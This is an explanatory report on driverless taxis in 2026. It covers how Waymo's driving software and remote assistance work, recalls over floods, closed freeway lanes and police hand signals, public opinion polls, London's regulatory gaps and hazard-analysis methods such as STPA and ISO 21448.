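# Preparing for the limits of AI and human judgement in driverless taxis and similar high-stakes uses

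## What a driverless taxi is and who makes its decisions

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, is a car that carries paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. People book one through a phone app. An automated driving system, made up of hardware and software, does all the driving while it is switched on. The largest American operator, Alphabet's Waymo, began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's research summary *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Other companies now run similar services in the United States, China and the Gulf.

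People still make many of the decisions that determine whether a ride goes well, but they make them earlier than a taxi driver would or from much further away. Anyone preparing for failures needs to know who these people are.

### One trip

A Waymo trip is a convenient example because Waymo has described its system at length, though in posts that also serve as advertising. According to Waymo's *Hailing your trip*, the rider sets a pickup point, gets an alert when the car is a minute away, unlocks the doors from the app and taps a button to start. She can then change the destination, call a support agent or tell the car to pull over. Under the rules in Waymo's *In-car features*, she may also use the in-car screens and the physical seat and window controls, but no other controls.

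The car senses the street with several kinds of sensor. Cameras pick up the colour of traffic lights and the words on signs. Lidar, which bounces laser light off the surroundings, measures shape and distance, while radar tracks speed and works through rain and fog that would stop a camera from seeing. Microphones listen for sirens, and Waymo (2026) reports that they often detect one before the emergency vehicle comes into view. The software also has a detailed stored map, which frees computing power for whatever has changed since the mapping, such as a temporary stop sign. Waymo insists in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that cameras alone are not enough. Tesla takes the opposite approach and does without lidar, as the Vietnamese news site Soha notes in *Tesla Cybercab chính thức đi vào hoạt động* (2026).

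Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how its software chooses a path. A fast component merges the sensor readings into a running list of objects around the car. A slower one, a model trained on both images and text, interprets rare or strange scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire ahead, and the slower model can prompt the car to turn round or take another route even though the lanes around the fire may be physically clear. A third component combines the two outputs, predicts how other road users will move and generates a path for the car. Before the car follows that path, a separate program checks it against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a backstop if the path breaks either or risks a collision.

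The division between fast and slow matters because the slower model cannot keep up with traffic. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the slower model resembles Tesla's software as Tesla describes it, and the fast component is what makes Waymo's system a hybrid.

Sometimes the scene stays ambiguous, and the car sends a question to a person in an operations centre. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Waymo put the average wait for an answer at "a matter of seconds". The software keeps driving in the meantime and settles the vast majority of these questions before anyone replies. It can also reject the advice. In one video Waymo published, a remote assistant suggested a route and the car held back because a cyclist was about to cross it.

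The trip ends at the drop-off point, which may be a store's car park rather than its front door, according to Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs*. It can also end early, because the software looks for a safe place to pull over after a collision or if the car cannot keep a stable connection to the operations centre.

### What Level 4 means

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the usual scale of driving automation, from Level 0 to Level 5. The levels that matter for robotaxis are 2, 3 and 4, which differ in what the human still has to do.

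At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at every moment. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise work this way. At Level 3, the driver may stop watching in certain conditions, but must stay in the seat and take over on request. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a system that drives in slow, dense traffic on a divided highway and, when the traffic clears, alerts the driver in time for her to resume driving. Level 4 vehicles, which include robotaxis, need no human supervision, but only within stated conditions. Level 5 would remove those conditions, and IIHS notes that no such vehicle exists.

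The levels of driving automation, including Level 4, describe which role the designers have assigned to whom, not how well a car drives. The *Taxonomy* gives the example of a driver who ignores the road while cruise control is on. She still has the role of driver, even though she is neglecting it. Similarly, a Level 4 car that drives badly is still Level 4.

The stated conditions, which are the roads, weather, speeds and times in which the system is meant to drive, make up its operational design domain. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of freeway traffic jams for one system and a single neighbourhood in good weather for another. Shrinking the domain is the quickest safety measure available, because a company can take a class of road off the map overnight without improving how the software drives.

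A Level 4 system has no driver to fall back on, so it has to handle its own failures. When it cannot continue, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state, usually a stop. Some risk can remain, because the safety of a stop depends on where the car stops. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* that more than 100 robotaxis halted in a single malfunction in the Chinese city. Nobody was hurt, but some passengers were stranded in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides.

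Two kinds of people support the software, and news reports often fail to distinguish them. A safety driver sits in the vehicle, watches the system and can take over. Companies use safety drivers when they test in a new place, as Baidu is doing in London. Remote assistants answer queries from the vehicle or suggest a path from a distance, but they don't steer it.

Assisting and driving are less distinct than the definition implies. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that its staff never drive the cars remotely. Waymo said the same, though it has a tool that lets a trained agent prompt a stranded car to move off a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, it had used this tool only in training. Tesla said its operators can, as a last resort, take direct control of a stationary car and drive it at up to 10 mph. A city that asks a company whether it uses "remote assistance" should also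 ask whether anyone can move the car remotely.

### Who decides what, and how long they have

Engineers have the most time to make their decisions. They choose the driving from which the software learns and the situations in which they test it. They used to build a separate module for each task, such as detecting pedestrians or reading traffic lights. Waymo now trains fewer and larger models, so that data rather than hand-written assumptions determine what the software treats as relevant. This makes the choice of examples more important. Engineers simulate events that are too rare to wait for. For example, Waymo (2026) shows a simulated car evading a vehicle that is driving the wrong way. The company also uses a program called the Critic to flag poor driving in its records, trains the software on better alternatives, and releases the new version once its safety process finds no unreasonable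 risk. This process can still miss an event that the fleet has never met and nobody has thought to simulate.

On the road, the software has fractions of a second to decide, and nobody else involved can act that fast. Waymo says explicitly that its remote assistance is not meant to prevent collisions. A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and the company's American centres, and 250 milliseconds for centres abroad, and the remote assistant then needs more time to read the question.

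Remote assistants work on a timescale of seconds. They may check whether a car is empty, interpret an odd road closure or suggest a way round an obstacle. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 of them were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000, or one person for every 43 cars. This ratio can work only if the questions are short and fairly rare. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, records that all seven companies the office asked refused to disclose how often their staff step in. The same investigation cites a Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information, so the software can refuse bad advice but does not always do so.

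Managers decide where the service goes next and how fast the fleet grows. They have months to decide, and they must also consider investors and competitors. Waymo enters a city through closed-course trials and then phased testing on public roads, as Isabella Paoletto describes in Newsweek's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Even so, the company plans to grow fivefold in 14 months, according to a report by the news site Semafor that Stumpf (2026) relays in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. Everyone else involved, from remote assistants to fire crews, would have to handle that growth.

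The US federal government mostly does not approve driverless taxis in advance. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can examine the certification afterwards. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) shows that the agency opened its review of the certification for the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, on 3 September 2026, the day Tesla put the car into service. States can regulate the service itself, and they can act quickly. California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November 2026, two days after three of the company's cars drove into a closed construction zone.

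Police and fire crews are last in the chain of decision-makers, and they did not choose to be part of it. They decide which road to close, which car to wave through and whether to move a vehicle that is in the way. An officer directing traffic must decide before an approaching car reaches her, and she has to assume that it will respond correctly to her hand signals. Waymo's cars have failed to do so often enough that the company issued a software recall, which is a formal notice of a safety defect whose remedy is a software change or a limit on where the vehicle drives. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the cars did not reliably stay stopped for police hand signals, and that the company was still working on a remedy at the end of November.

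The officer can see the scene but has seconds to act and knows little about the software. The engineers know the software and had months to work on it, but they were never at that junction. Much of the practical preparation is getting each side to share what it knows with the other before the car arrives.

### The industry in late 2026

Waymo's recalls in November 2026 covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet, and the company was operating in 15 American cities. In February it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week nationwide. By September it was giving about 357,000 a week in California alone, a record for the state, according to official figures in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Hubbard adds that the cars now drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger. This matters to cities because an empty car can block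 a fire engine just as a full one can.

Tesla is smaller but growing fast. It began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 and had 45 Cybercabs on the Texas register when that model entered service. By 17 November 2026 the register listed 1,507 Tesla vehicles, including 773 Cybercabs, and 1,321 Waymo vehicles, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Registration does not show that a car is carrying riders, so these figures are upper limits on the number of working taxis. On 19 November Tesla opened Cybercab rides in Dallas, its second city for the model, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* (2026) reports that Tesla claimed one million miles without supervision at the Cybercab's launch, while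 Waymo had passed 200 million.

The largest Chinese service in these comparisons, Baidu's Apollo Go, had reached 30 cities by October 2026 and logged more than 390 million kilometres, according to Baidu (2026). Such totals can include kilometres driven with a safety driver aboard, which may still be described as "autonomous". When Baidu announced its London tests in July, it reported over 330 million kilometres as of May, of which more than 220 million were fully driverless (Baidu, 2026). The service completed 3.2 million driverless rides in the first quarter of the year, or roughly 250,000 a week. Soha reported in September that Zoox had clearance for up to 2,500 of its box-shaped vehicles, but the number in service was not available.

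### What it means to be prepared

Preparedness for a city, agency or company means being able to foresee failures, limit their harm, respond to them as they happen, and correct their cause. No single body can do all four. For example, a software company cannot clear a junction, and the fire department that can do so cannot rewrite the driving software.

Waymo's recall documents list eight occasions between 1 October and 6 November 2026 on which its cars entered closed freeway lanes, so by the second week of November another was easy to foresee. Three more followed on 9 November. When a Waymo then tried to pass a rolling roadblock on the shoulder, the police blocked the shoulder too. California's ban and Waymo's own withdrawal from freeways nationwide limited the harm, and the company reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. Earlier corrective steps had not kept the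 cars out of construction zones. The cause remains, and Waymo will have to prove that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they return to California's freeways.

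## What the public expects and what places have prepared

In May 2026 the British government invited companies to apply to run driverless taxis. The roads minister, Simon Lightwood, called such vehicles "a transformative opportunity" in the Department for Transport's *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026). Most of the public is less keen, and more Londoners oppose the cars than support them.

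A city that expects a driverless taxi service should measure public opinion, because people's expectations of the cars will shape how they react to the first bad failure. It should also measure its own readiness. A simple way to do this is to list the rules, permits, powers and plans in force on the day the service carries its first paying passenger.

### What people tell pollsters

Wanting to ride in a driverless taxi, trusting it to drive well and accepting it on one's street are separate attitudes. A minicab driver, for example, may think the cars are safe and still want them banned.

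YouGov surveyed 1,053 London adults online between 12 and 19 June 2026 for the Greater London Authority (GLA), the capital's regional government. According to the GLA's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026), 42% opposed the use of driverless cars in London "in principle", 29% supported it and 23% neither supported nor opposed it. When asked about riding in one, 29% thought they were likely to and 61% thought they were unlikely to. The only question about trust concerned personal data, and 17% trusted the companies with it. The poll did not measure how many Londoners trust the cars' driving.

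Respondents could also choose up to three worries. Nearly half (48%) chose the car's ability to respond to unexpected situations, ahead of collisions (41%) and technical failure (39%). Only 6% chose congestion, which worries London's politicians much more. The public's main worry is consistent with Waymo's recent trouble on American freeways, which has come from a construction zone and a police roadblock rather than from ordinary traffic.

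National poll results vary with the question. In a January 2026 Go.Compare survey of 2,000 UK adults, 46% said they would not feel safe using a driverless taxi, according to GB News' *Britons avoid driverless cars despite major brands launching trials across London soon*. In a later YouGov poll of eight countries, 73% of British respondents expressed discomfort. People can feel uneasy about something they believe to be safe, which may explain part of the difference.

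It can also be unclear what a poll measured. Cars.ru's *Британцы сильнее всех в мире не любят беспилотные автомобили* describes the 73% in its text as uncomfortable with allowing the cars on British roads, but in its table as uncomfortable with being inside one. The article presents Singapore as the enthusiastic exception, with 43% comfortable, but the table shows 44% uncomfortable, so even the keenest of the eight countries is about evenly split. In the United States, 63% are uncomfortable.

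In a January 2025 survey by the American motoring organisation AAA, 61% of drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, down from 66% a year earlier, according to F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). AAA also found that 13% would trust one, up from 9%, and that 53% would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. Kelley Blue Book gives the sample as 888 adults and the margin of error as 4.4 points. If the 2024 sample was about the same size, the margin on the change in fear is roughly six points, so the five-point fall may be noise. The rise in trust is of borderline statistical significance, and trust had been higher in 2022, at 15%.

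By contrast, the AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), which covers a longer period, reports that comfort with fully automated robotaxis fell over those six years. Its annual survey covers licensed drivers who know at least something about automation, and the question concerned Level 5 vehicles, not the Level 4 ones now in service.

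It is harder to establish whether riding in a driverless taxi changes people's minds about the technology. Matthew Conde of AAA Idaho recalled that his trip in Arizona was exciting at first but felt like any other car journey by the end, though that is one person's experience. Even a large survey comparing riders with non-riders would mislead, because riders chose to ride and were presumably less worried already. Surveying the same people before and after their first ride would be better.

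In its new London service, Uber may match anyone who orders a standard ride with a car driven by software from Wayve, a British company, and the customer can switch to a conventional car before it arrives (Uber, 2026). A city could ask Uber what share of customers switch. That share would be another measure of people's willingness to ride in these cars, based on what they do, as long as Uber counted separately those who had asked for a Wayve car in the app.

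The public is wary overall, but a minority is keen enough to fill a small fleet. Uber had over 140,000 sign-ups in London at launch, which is more than 9,000 for each of the 15 cars but only about 1.4% of the city's almost 10 million people. People can also expect a technology without wanting it. In a survey covered by Insurance Journal (2019), 55% of respondents believed that most cars would be able to drive themselves by 2029, but only 19% would be comfortable putting family members in a self-driving car.

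### Why people misjudge the risk in both directions

People demand more safety when somebody else is in control. Jonathan Wolff estimated in 2006 that British train operators were willing to spend tens of millions of pounds for each life saved, while cheap improvements to car safety went unfunded, even though cars are far more dangerous. The psychologist Paul Slovic and others found that people exaggerate risks that seem new, artificial, catastrophic or beyond their control. Robotaxis are new and artificial, and passengers don't control the driving.

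The AAA Foundation's results only partly fit this explanation. Drivers came to prefer Level 2 systems, which leave them in charge, and grew less comfortable with robotaxis. But they grew more comfortable with fully automated trains, where passengers have no control either. The trains' rails and people's long familiarity with them may matter as much as control.

Publicised failures appear to move opinion quickly. Hawkins reports in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says* that the share of American drivers who told AAA they were too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% the following spring. Several prominent crashes happened in between, two of them fatal, including one in which an Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Trust fell again between 2022 and 2024, when a car run by the robotaxi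 company Cruise dragged an injured pedestrian in San Francisco. Polls taken before and after an event cannot prove that it caused the change, but the timing is consistent with that explanation in both cases.

This reaction is partly reasonable, because a mistake by one robotaxi may recur in every car that runs the same software, while we learn little about other drivers from one person's mistake. One filmed failure can therefore provide information that a million uneventful miles do not. A city should ask whether other cars share the fault before it dismisses the alarm.

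Smooth rides can mislead people in the opposite direction. Steven Shladover, an engineer who spent decades on automated driving research, writes in Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* that American drivers have an injury crash about once in 61,000 hours and a fatal one about once in 3.6 million. Suppose a robotaxi had injury crashes ten times as often. A commuter who took 500 half-hour rides would spend 250 hours in it and still have about a 96% chance of avoiding an injury crash. In a car as safe as the average human driver, the chance would be 99.6%, so she could not tell from her own rides which car was safer.

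Surveys show that some people trust automation more than they should. In an AAA survey described in Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*, 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive without any supervision, though those systems need constant supervision. The survey doesn't establish the cause of this overtrust, which may come as much from the names as from any smooth ride.

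People who trust machines too much can also become alarmed when one fails. *Responsible AI*, from the Responsible Technology Institute, describes an Oxford workshop in June 2022 where researchers and companies discussed a common belief that people make mistakes and machines do not. They cited the Post Office scandal, in which British prosecutors took hundreds of sub-postmasters to court because they assumed that the accounting software could not be wrong. Designers expect failures, but a public that does not will feel deceived by the first serious one. The institute recommends less hype and more openness about error, as in aviation, where passengers know that things go wrong and still fly.

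### Two ways of arguing that a car is safe

Companies tend to answer public doubts with statistics. Jack Stilgoe, a social scientist who studies the governance of new technology, has examined why this often fails to persuade. Between 2019 and 2021, he and his team interviewed 50 developers, researchers and policymakers in Britain, the rest of Europe and the United States. The interviewees talked about safety in two ways.

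The first, which he calls safety-in-numbers, is based on performance. Human drivers kill a known number of people, so a company need only show that its cars do better. One AI researcher expected the cars to become three, then five, then ten times safer than people, until governments made them compulsory. Other interviewees criticised the numbers. A hundred miles on a straight road prove little, and one researcher said that a hundred million miles in the Nevada desert would not help him in London.

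Supporters of the second, safety-by-design, wanted to know why the system should be safe in the first place, including what happens when a component fails and whether anyone can explain the software's decisions. They had more often worked on the safety of other complex machines. One safety engineer, considering a roadside transmitter that communicates with the cars, asked "what's my back up?" Another thought a company should start by assuming its system will kill someone and then look for how it would happen.

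The two camps disagreed about whether statistics could take the place of explanations. A developer who favoured statistics pointed out that people accept vaccines without understanding them, because the evidence shows that they do more good than harm. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands a full explanation of every decision, but it is weaker where the statistics come from different streets or the event is too rare to have shown up in them. A city should therefore ask for both statistics and explanations.

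Stilgoe also drew on workshops with 150 members of the public in five places in Britain. Participants asked what the cars were for, a question most of the engineers had left out. Their support depended on proof of safety, but also on who would benefit, what would happen to jobs and who would be accountable. One participant accepted that the industry would learn from accidents but did not want those accidents to involve their own family. The interviews and workshops took place before driverless taxis were common, and they cannot show how many people hold each view today. But the same argument has since taken place in London.

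### London on the first day

Uber and Wayve began offering autonomous rides to the public in London on 3 September 2026, in electric Fords with a licensed driver behind the wheel. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, had approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year supervised trial (Nordqvist, 2026, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*). More than 100,000 people had already joined the waiting list.

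The legal preparation for that service was complete. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the law requires a human driver because the cars hold private hire licences, the British category for minicabs. Business Motoring's *TfL grants Wayve and Uber Private Hire Vehicle licences* adds that the operator, the driver and the vehicle all needed licences from the same authority. The driver keeps legal responsibility for the journey, according to Mondaq's *Autonomous Taxis Move One Step Closer In London*. This settles, for now, a question about responsibility that researchers writing in Insurance Journal found most people cannot answer for a driverless taxi.

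The drivers have been needed. During a demonstration two days before the launch, one took back control at a junction near Big Ben, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*. UA.News' *Uber launches Britain's first autonomous taxi service in London*, citing Autocar, reports that a car later stopped in Whitehall behind a vehicle parked in the middle of the road, apparently treating it as the end of a queue, and the driver had to steer round it. Neither event was dangerous, but without a driver, the car would have had to solve the problem alone or ask a remote assistant. Bangor University warns that safety drivers who rarely drive may lose the driving skills they are there to provide.

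London was much less ready for cars without drivers. These need a permit from the national Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which cannot issue one for London unless TfL consents. The national rules took effect on 15 May, and the government published guidance for applicants, local authorities and emergency crews, according to Digital Policy Alert. TfL had not published guidance on how it would decide whether to consent.

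| Needed for a driverless service | On 3 September 2026 | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| National permit rules | In force | In force, but no applications by 15 October |
| National guidance for emergency crews | Available | Available |
| TfL's guidance on consent | Unpublished | Still unpublished in mid-November |
| A permit for any operator | None | None by mid-November |
| TfL's power to set permit conditions | None | None, though the mayor wants more control |

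TfL (2025) had already named five outcomes it wanted, including a safer, more accessible and more secure road network. But an operator cannot tell from these how many cars it may run or what it must do when one blocks a fire engine.

The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) details the gaps. The Assembly, which scrutinises the mayor, heard no convincing plan for a passenger who falls ill or is assaulted in a car with no driver, and heard that dealings with emergency services were disjointed. Its members doubted that safety figures from American cities would hold in London. They wanted the city to decide which transport problems it was trying to solve before accepting the companies' model. Stilgoe's workshop participants had raised much the same point.

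The trade body techUK replied that the Assembly had overlooked the technology's record and the national safeguards, which include approval before a car may operate and monitoring afterwards. Those safeguards are substantial, but national government is responsible for them. TfL's strategy director, Christine Calderato, told the Assembly that "we have no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street" (Wright, 2026, *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*). TfL might negotiate limits on numbers or areas before it consents, but it is unclear who could enforce them.

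### What has changed since

On launch day TfL expected to issue its guidance "shortly", but it still had not done so ten weeks later, in mid-November, according to Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*. Waymo had hoped to open a full service in London by September but is now not expected to start there until 2027. Lyft, which plans to run Baidu's cars in the city, was also waiting for the guidance.

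Accounts of a city's readiness can differ, so it is worth looking for the documents themselves. In July, techUK referred to pilot applications that TfL was already considering, but in September TfL said that no operator had begun the approval process for driverless vehicles.

Mayor Sadiq Khan wants a cap on the number of robotaxis and greater powers for TfL, according to Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses*. On 3 December the London Assembly called for research into a model led by public transport, according to its *Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology* (2026).

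The law requires a driver in the seat until an operator obtains a permit, so the delay has not exposed Londoners to unregulated driverless taxis. But the delay is useful only if TfL uses it to settle its requirements, because operators need to know them before they can train staff or agree procedures with the police.

### California's advantage

California is better prepared in one respect, because its regulator has shown that it can restrict a service already on the road. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles withdrew Cruise's permission to run driverless taxis in San Francisco after the company failed to report the 2023 dragging incident fully and promptly. It also barred Waymo from the freeways in November 2026.

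The same record shows the limits of California's preparation. LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* reports that Waymo had recalled 3,900 cars in June over the risk of entering closed construction zones, after several incidents in California and Arizona. The regulator was ready to stop the cars in November, but neither it nor Waymo had prevented the failure from happening again.

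California's power also belongs to the state, so the closest British equivalent is the DVSA, which has not yet issued a permit it could withdraw. Under the present rules, if a driverless car began blocking junctions in London, TfL would have to ask the DVSA to act.

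## Listing the ways the driving software can fail

Waymo and California's regulator learned how the cars handle closed freeway lanes only after some of the cars drove into one. Writing down the likely failures before a service opens is safer. Engineers call this hazard analysis, and they do it for aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear power stations. A city cannot inspect the driving software, but it can still take part because it knows things the operator may not, such as which underpass floods first.

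### From losses to protections

One established method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed. In the *STPA Handbook*, the analysis starts with losses, which can be anything the people concerned would find unacceptable. Deaths and injuries are obvious examples, but a fire chief might add a delayed fire engine. *UniSTPA* (2025), an analysis of software that drives in cities while a human stands ready to take over, lists injury, damage to the vehicle, disruption of traffic and loss of users' trust.

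The next step in STPA is to list the hazards, which are states of the vehicle that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. "The vehicle enters water too deep to cross" is a hazard, but a flood is not, because car designers can't control the rain. The description of a hazard also should not name a faulty part. An analyst who starts from "camera failure" may overlook cases where the camera works and the car drives into the water anyway. The handbook recommends no more than about seven to ten hazards, since gaps are hard to spot in a long list.

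Lists of failures made for other vehicles need adapting for robotaxis. One hazard in *UniSTPA* is failing to hand over control safely when the system degrades. A robotaxi has nobody to hand over to, so the nearest equivalent is stopping somewhere dangerous.

Each hazard implies a requirement, such as that the vehicle must not enter water too deep to cross. A good analysis adds a second requirement in case the vehicle fails to meet the first. If the vehicle does enter deep water, somebody must notice and get the passengers out.

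The analyst then looks for situations where each hazard could arise. She draws a diagram of who controls what, from the software and the remote assistants to managers and police officers. For each decision in the diagram, she asks when it would be dangerous and what could lead to it. The information may be wrong or late, the rule may be bad, or a correct instruction may not be followed. Each situation then needs a safeguard and someone responsible for providing it.

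### Parts that break and designs that fall short

ISO 26262, the international standard on malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic parts, covers failures such as a radar that stops working in the middle of a trip. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are still not good enough for the situation, such as a radar that cannot detect objects far enough away. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) point out in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* that ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse. A passenger opening the door into moving traffic might be an example.

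Waymo's 2026 recalls over floods, roadworks and hand signals were all due to how the cars behaved, not to broken parts. A company could therefore comply fully with ISO 26262 and still have all of these problems.

*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes the two kinds of shortcoming that ISO 21448 distinguishes. In a specification insufficiency, the engineers' description of what the car should do is incomplete or wrong. In a performance insufficiency, the car lacks the technical ability, such as enough computing power or sensor range. The two need different repairs. For example, a better sensor will not help a car that already detects floodwater but has no instruction to stop for it.

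The standard also sorts driving situations by whether the developer knows about them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known to the developer** | The car copes, and the developer has evidence that it does | The developer must change the software or keep the car away |
| **Unknown to the developer** | The car would cope, though nobody has checked | The car fails, and the failure comes as a surprise |

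Developers search for hazardous situations they don't yet know about. When they find one, they improve the software or shrink the operational design domain until the hazard is acceptably small. A known hazard can stay unfixed for months, so a city should ask the operator for its current list of known hazards.

No developer can show that it has found every hazardous situation. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) note that ISO 21448 gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for how many may remain unknown, and they expect some to remain so in any system this complex. They argue that engineers must also make the system resilient, meaning able to cope with events that nobody foresaw. For a robotaxi service, that would include having people who can reach a stuck car quickly, whatever the cause.

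### An officer hidden from view

A driverless car may detect an object but fail to understand what it means, recognise a danger but keep driving, stop where it endangers other people, or meet a situation that its training and testing didn't cover. A single incident can involve more than one of these failures.

In the recall over police hand signals, the software missed the meaning of an object. On 8 May 2026, officers were directing traffic at a junction, and a Waymo stopped when one of them signalled it to. Cross traffic then briefly hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. This account comes from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), which describes Waymo's recall filing.

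A Waymo crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), probably describes the same event, although the exact day is redacted. According to the report, the crash happened in Austin while the Waymo was moving at 8 mph and the other driver was following an officer's directions. Nobody reported an injury, but both cars needed towing. Waymo also recorded that the car was within its operational design domain, so the company expected its software to handle a junction under police control.

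A police officer's order to stop remains in force until she cancels it, even if a lorry passes in front of her. The software had detected the officer and stopped the car, so it would have passed a test of whether the car stops for hand signals. The developers also needed to test whether the car stays stopped when something blocks its view of her.

Waymo began sending out a software update in mid-September, four months after the crash. It finished on 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. AutoSpies attributes the late filing partly to talks between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should respond to officers directing traffic. Rivers reports that Waymo also issued a recall over closed freeway lanes on 19 November and still had no remedy for that problem at the end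 of the month.

Waymo could not avoid this fault by restricting where its cars drove, as it did with freeways, because police officers may direct traffic at any junction. Its cars therefore kept driving with the fault all summer. A city can make such encounters less frequent by telling operators in advance where officers will be directing traffic, for example around a stadium on match days.

### The flooded roads of 2026

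On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed", according to the company's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The current swept it into Salado Creek (AccuWeather, *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*, 2026). It was the second flood incident in San Antonio in two weeks (Electrek, 2026).

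The car had detected the danger but kept going. The school-bus recall of December 2025 involved a similar failure, in which cars stopped for a bus but set off again while its lights were still flashing.

Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Its safety board decided on a recall on 24 April, and the company filed it on 6 May for 3,791 vehicles. Waymo had so far changed only the maps and the weather limits, although Electrek likened the recall to a bug fix sent to every car at once. When NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall, it told the company to submit a description of the final remedy, which was still in development.

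The interim limits failed a month later in Atlanta. On 20 May, a weather station there measured 4.27 inches of rain in two hours, according to AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month* (2026). Waymo told FOX 5 Atlanta that an empty car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before the company's own triggers had taken effect (*Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*).

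Rachael Knudsen, a video journalist, was in another Waymo that afternoon. Her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). The car first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety in a flooded church car park. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for 5 to 10 minutes and then got out by itself. Under a bridge, it took the right-hand lane, where the water was deeper, while other cars were getting through on the left.

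Knudsen said a customer service agent had to reverse the car manually after the first and third stops. Since Waymo says its staff do not drive the cars remotely, the agent may only have prompted the car to reverse, which would feel the same to a passenger.

During her ride, the car drove into water while searching for a safe place to stop, so the fallback needed its own hazard analysis. The car also failed to use helpful evidence from the traffic in the next lane. Limits based on weather cannot help when the water comes from another source, such as a burst water main. The newspaper asked Waymo how a car would respond to one, and the company did not answer.

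Within days, Waymo had paused service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities. When heavy rain reached San Francisco in November, the visible problem was stopped cars. The company had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet, but the mayor counted at least five Waymos stuck in flooded streets on 18 November, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger's car stopped at a flooded junction, and staff needed half an hour to move it remotely into the right-hand lane.

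Waymo suspended its Bay Area service for the next storm at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the worst of the weather and after several days of talks with the city. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) also reports that the company gave no date for resuming. Pausing is a sound protection if the forecast is accurate, but it leaves people without rides in weather when many want them.

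Making the software more cautious can also cause problems. SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) suggests that Waymo overcorrected after earlier versions sometimes stopped in traffic for small puddles. That explanation is a guess, but making cars stop less often for standing water, so that they don't block roads, does raise the risk that one ends up in a creek.

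### Dangerous stops and unfamiliar events

A Waymo in San Francisco stopped at Oak and Cole Streets in the lane with the least water. It was fairly safe there, but it blocked the lane everyone else needed. Waymos had also blocked junctions during the city's power cut in December 2025.

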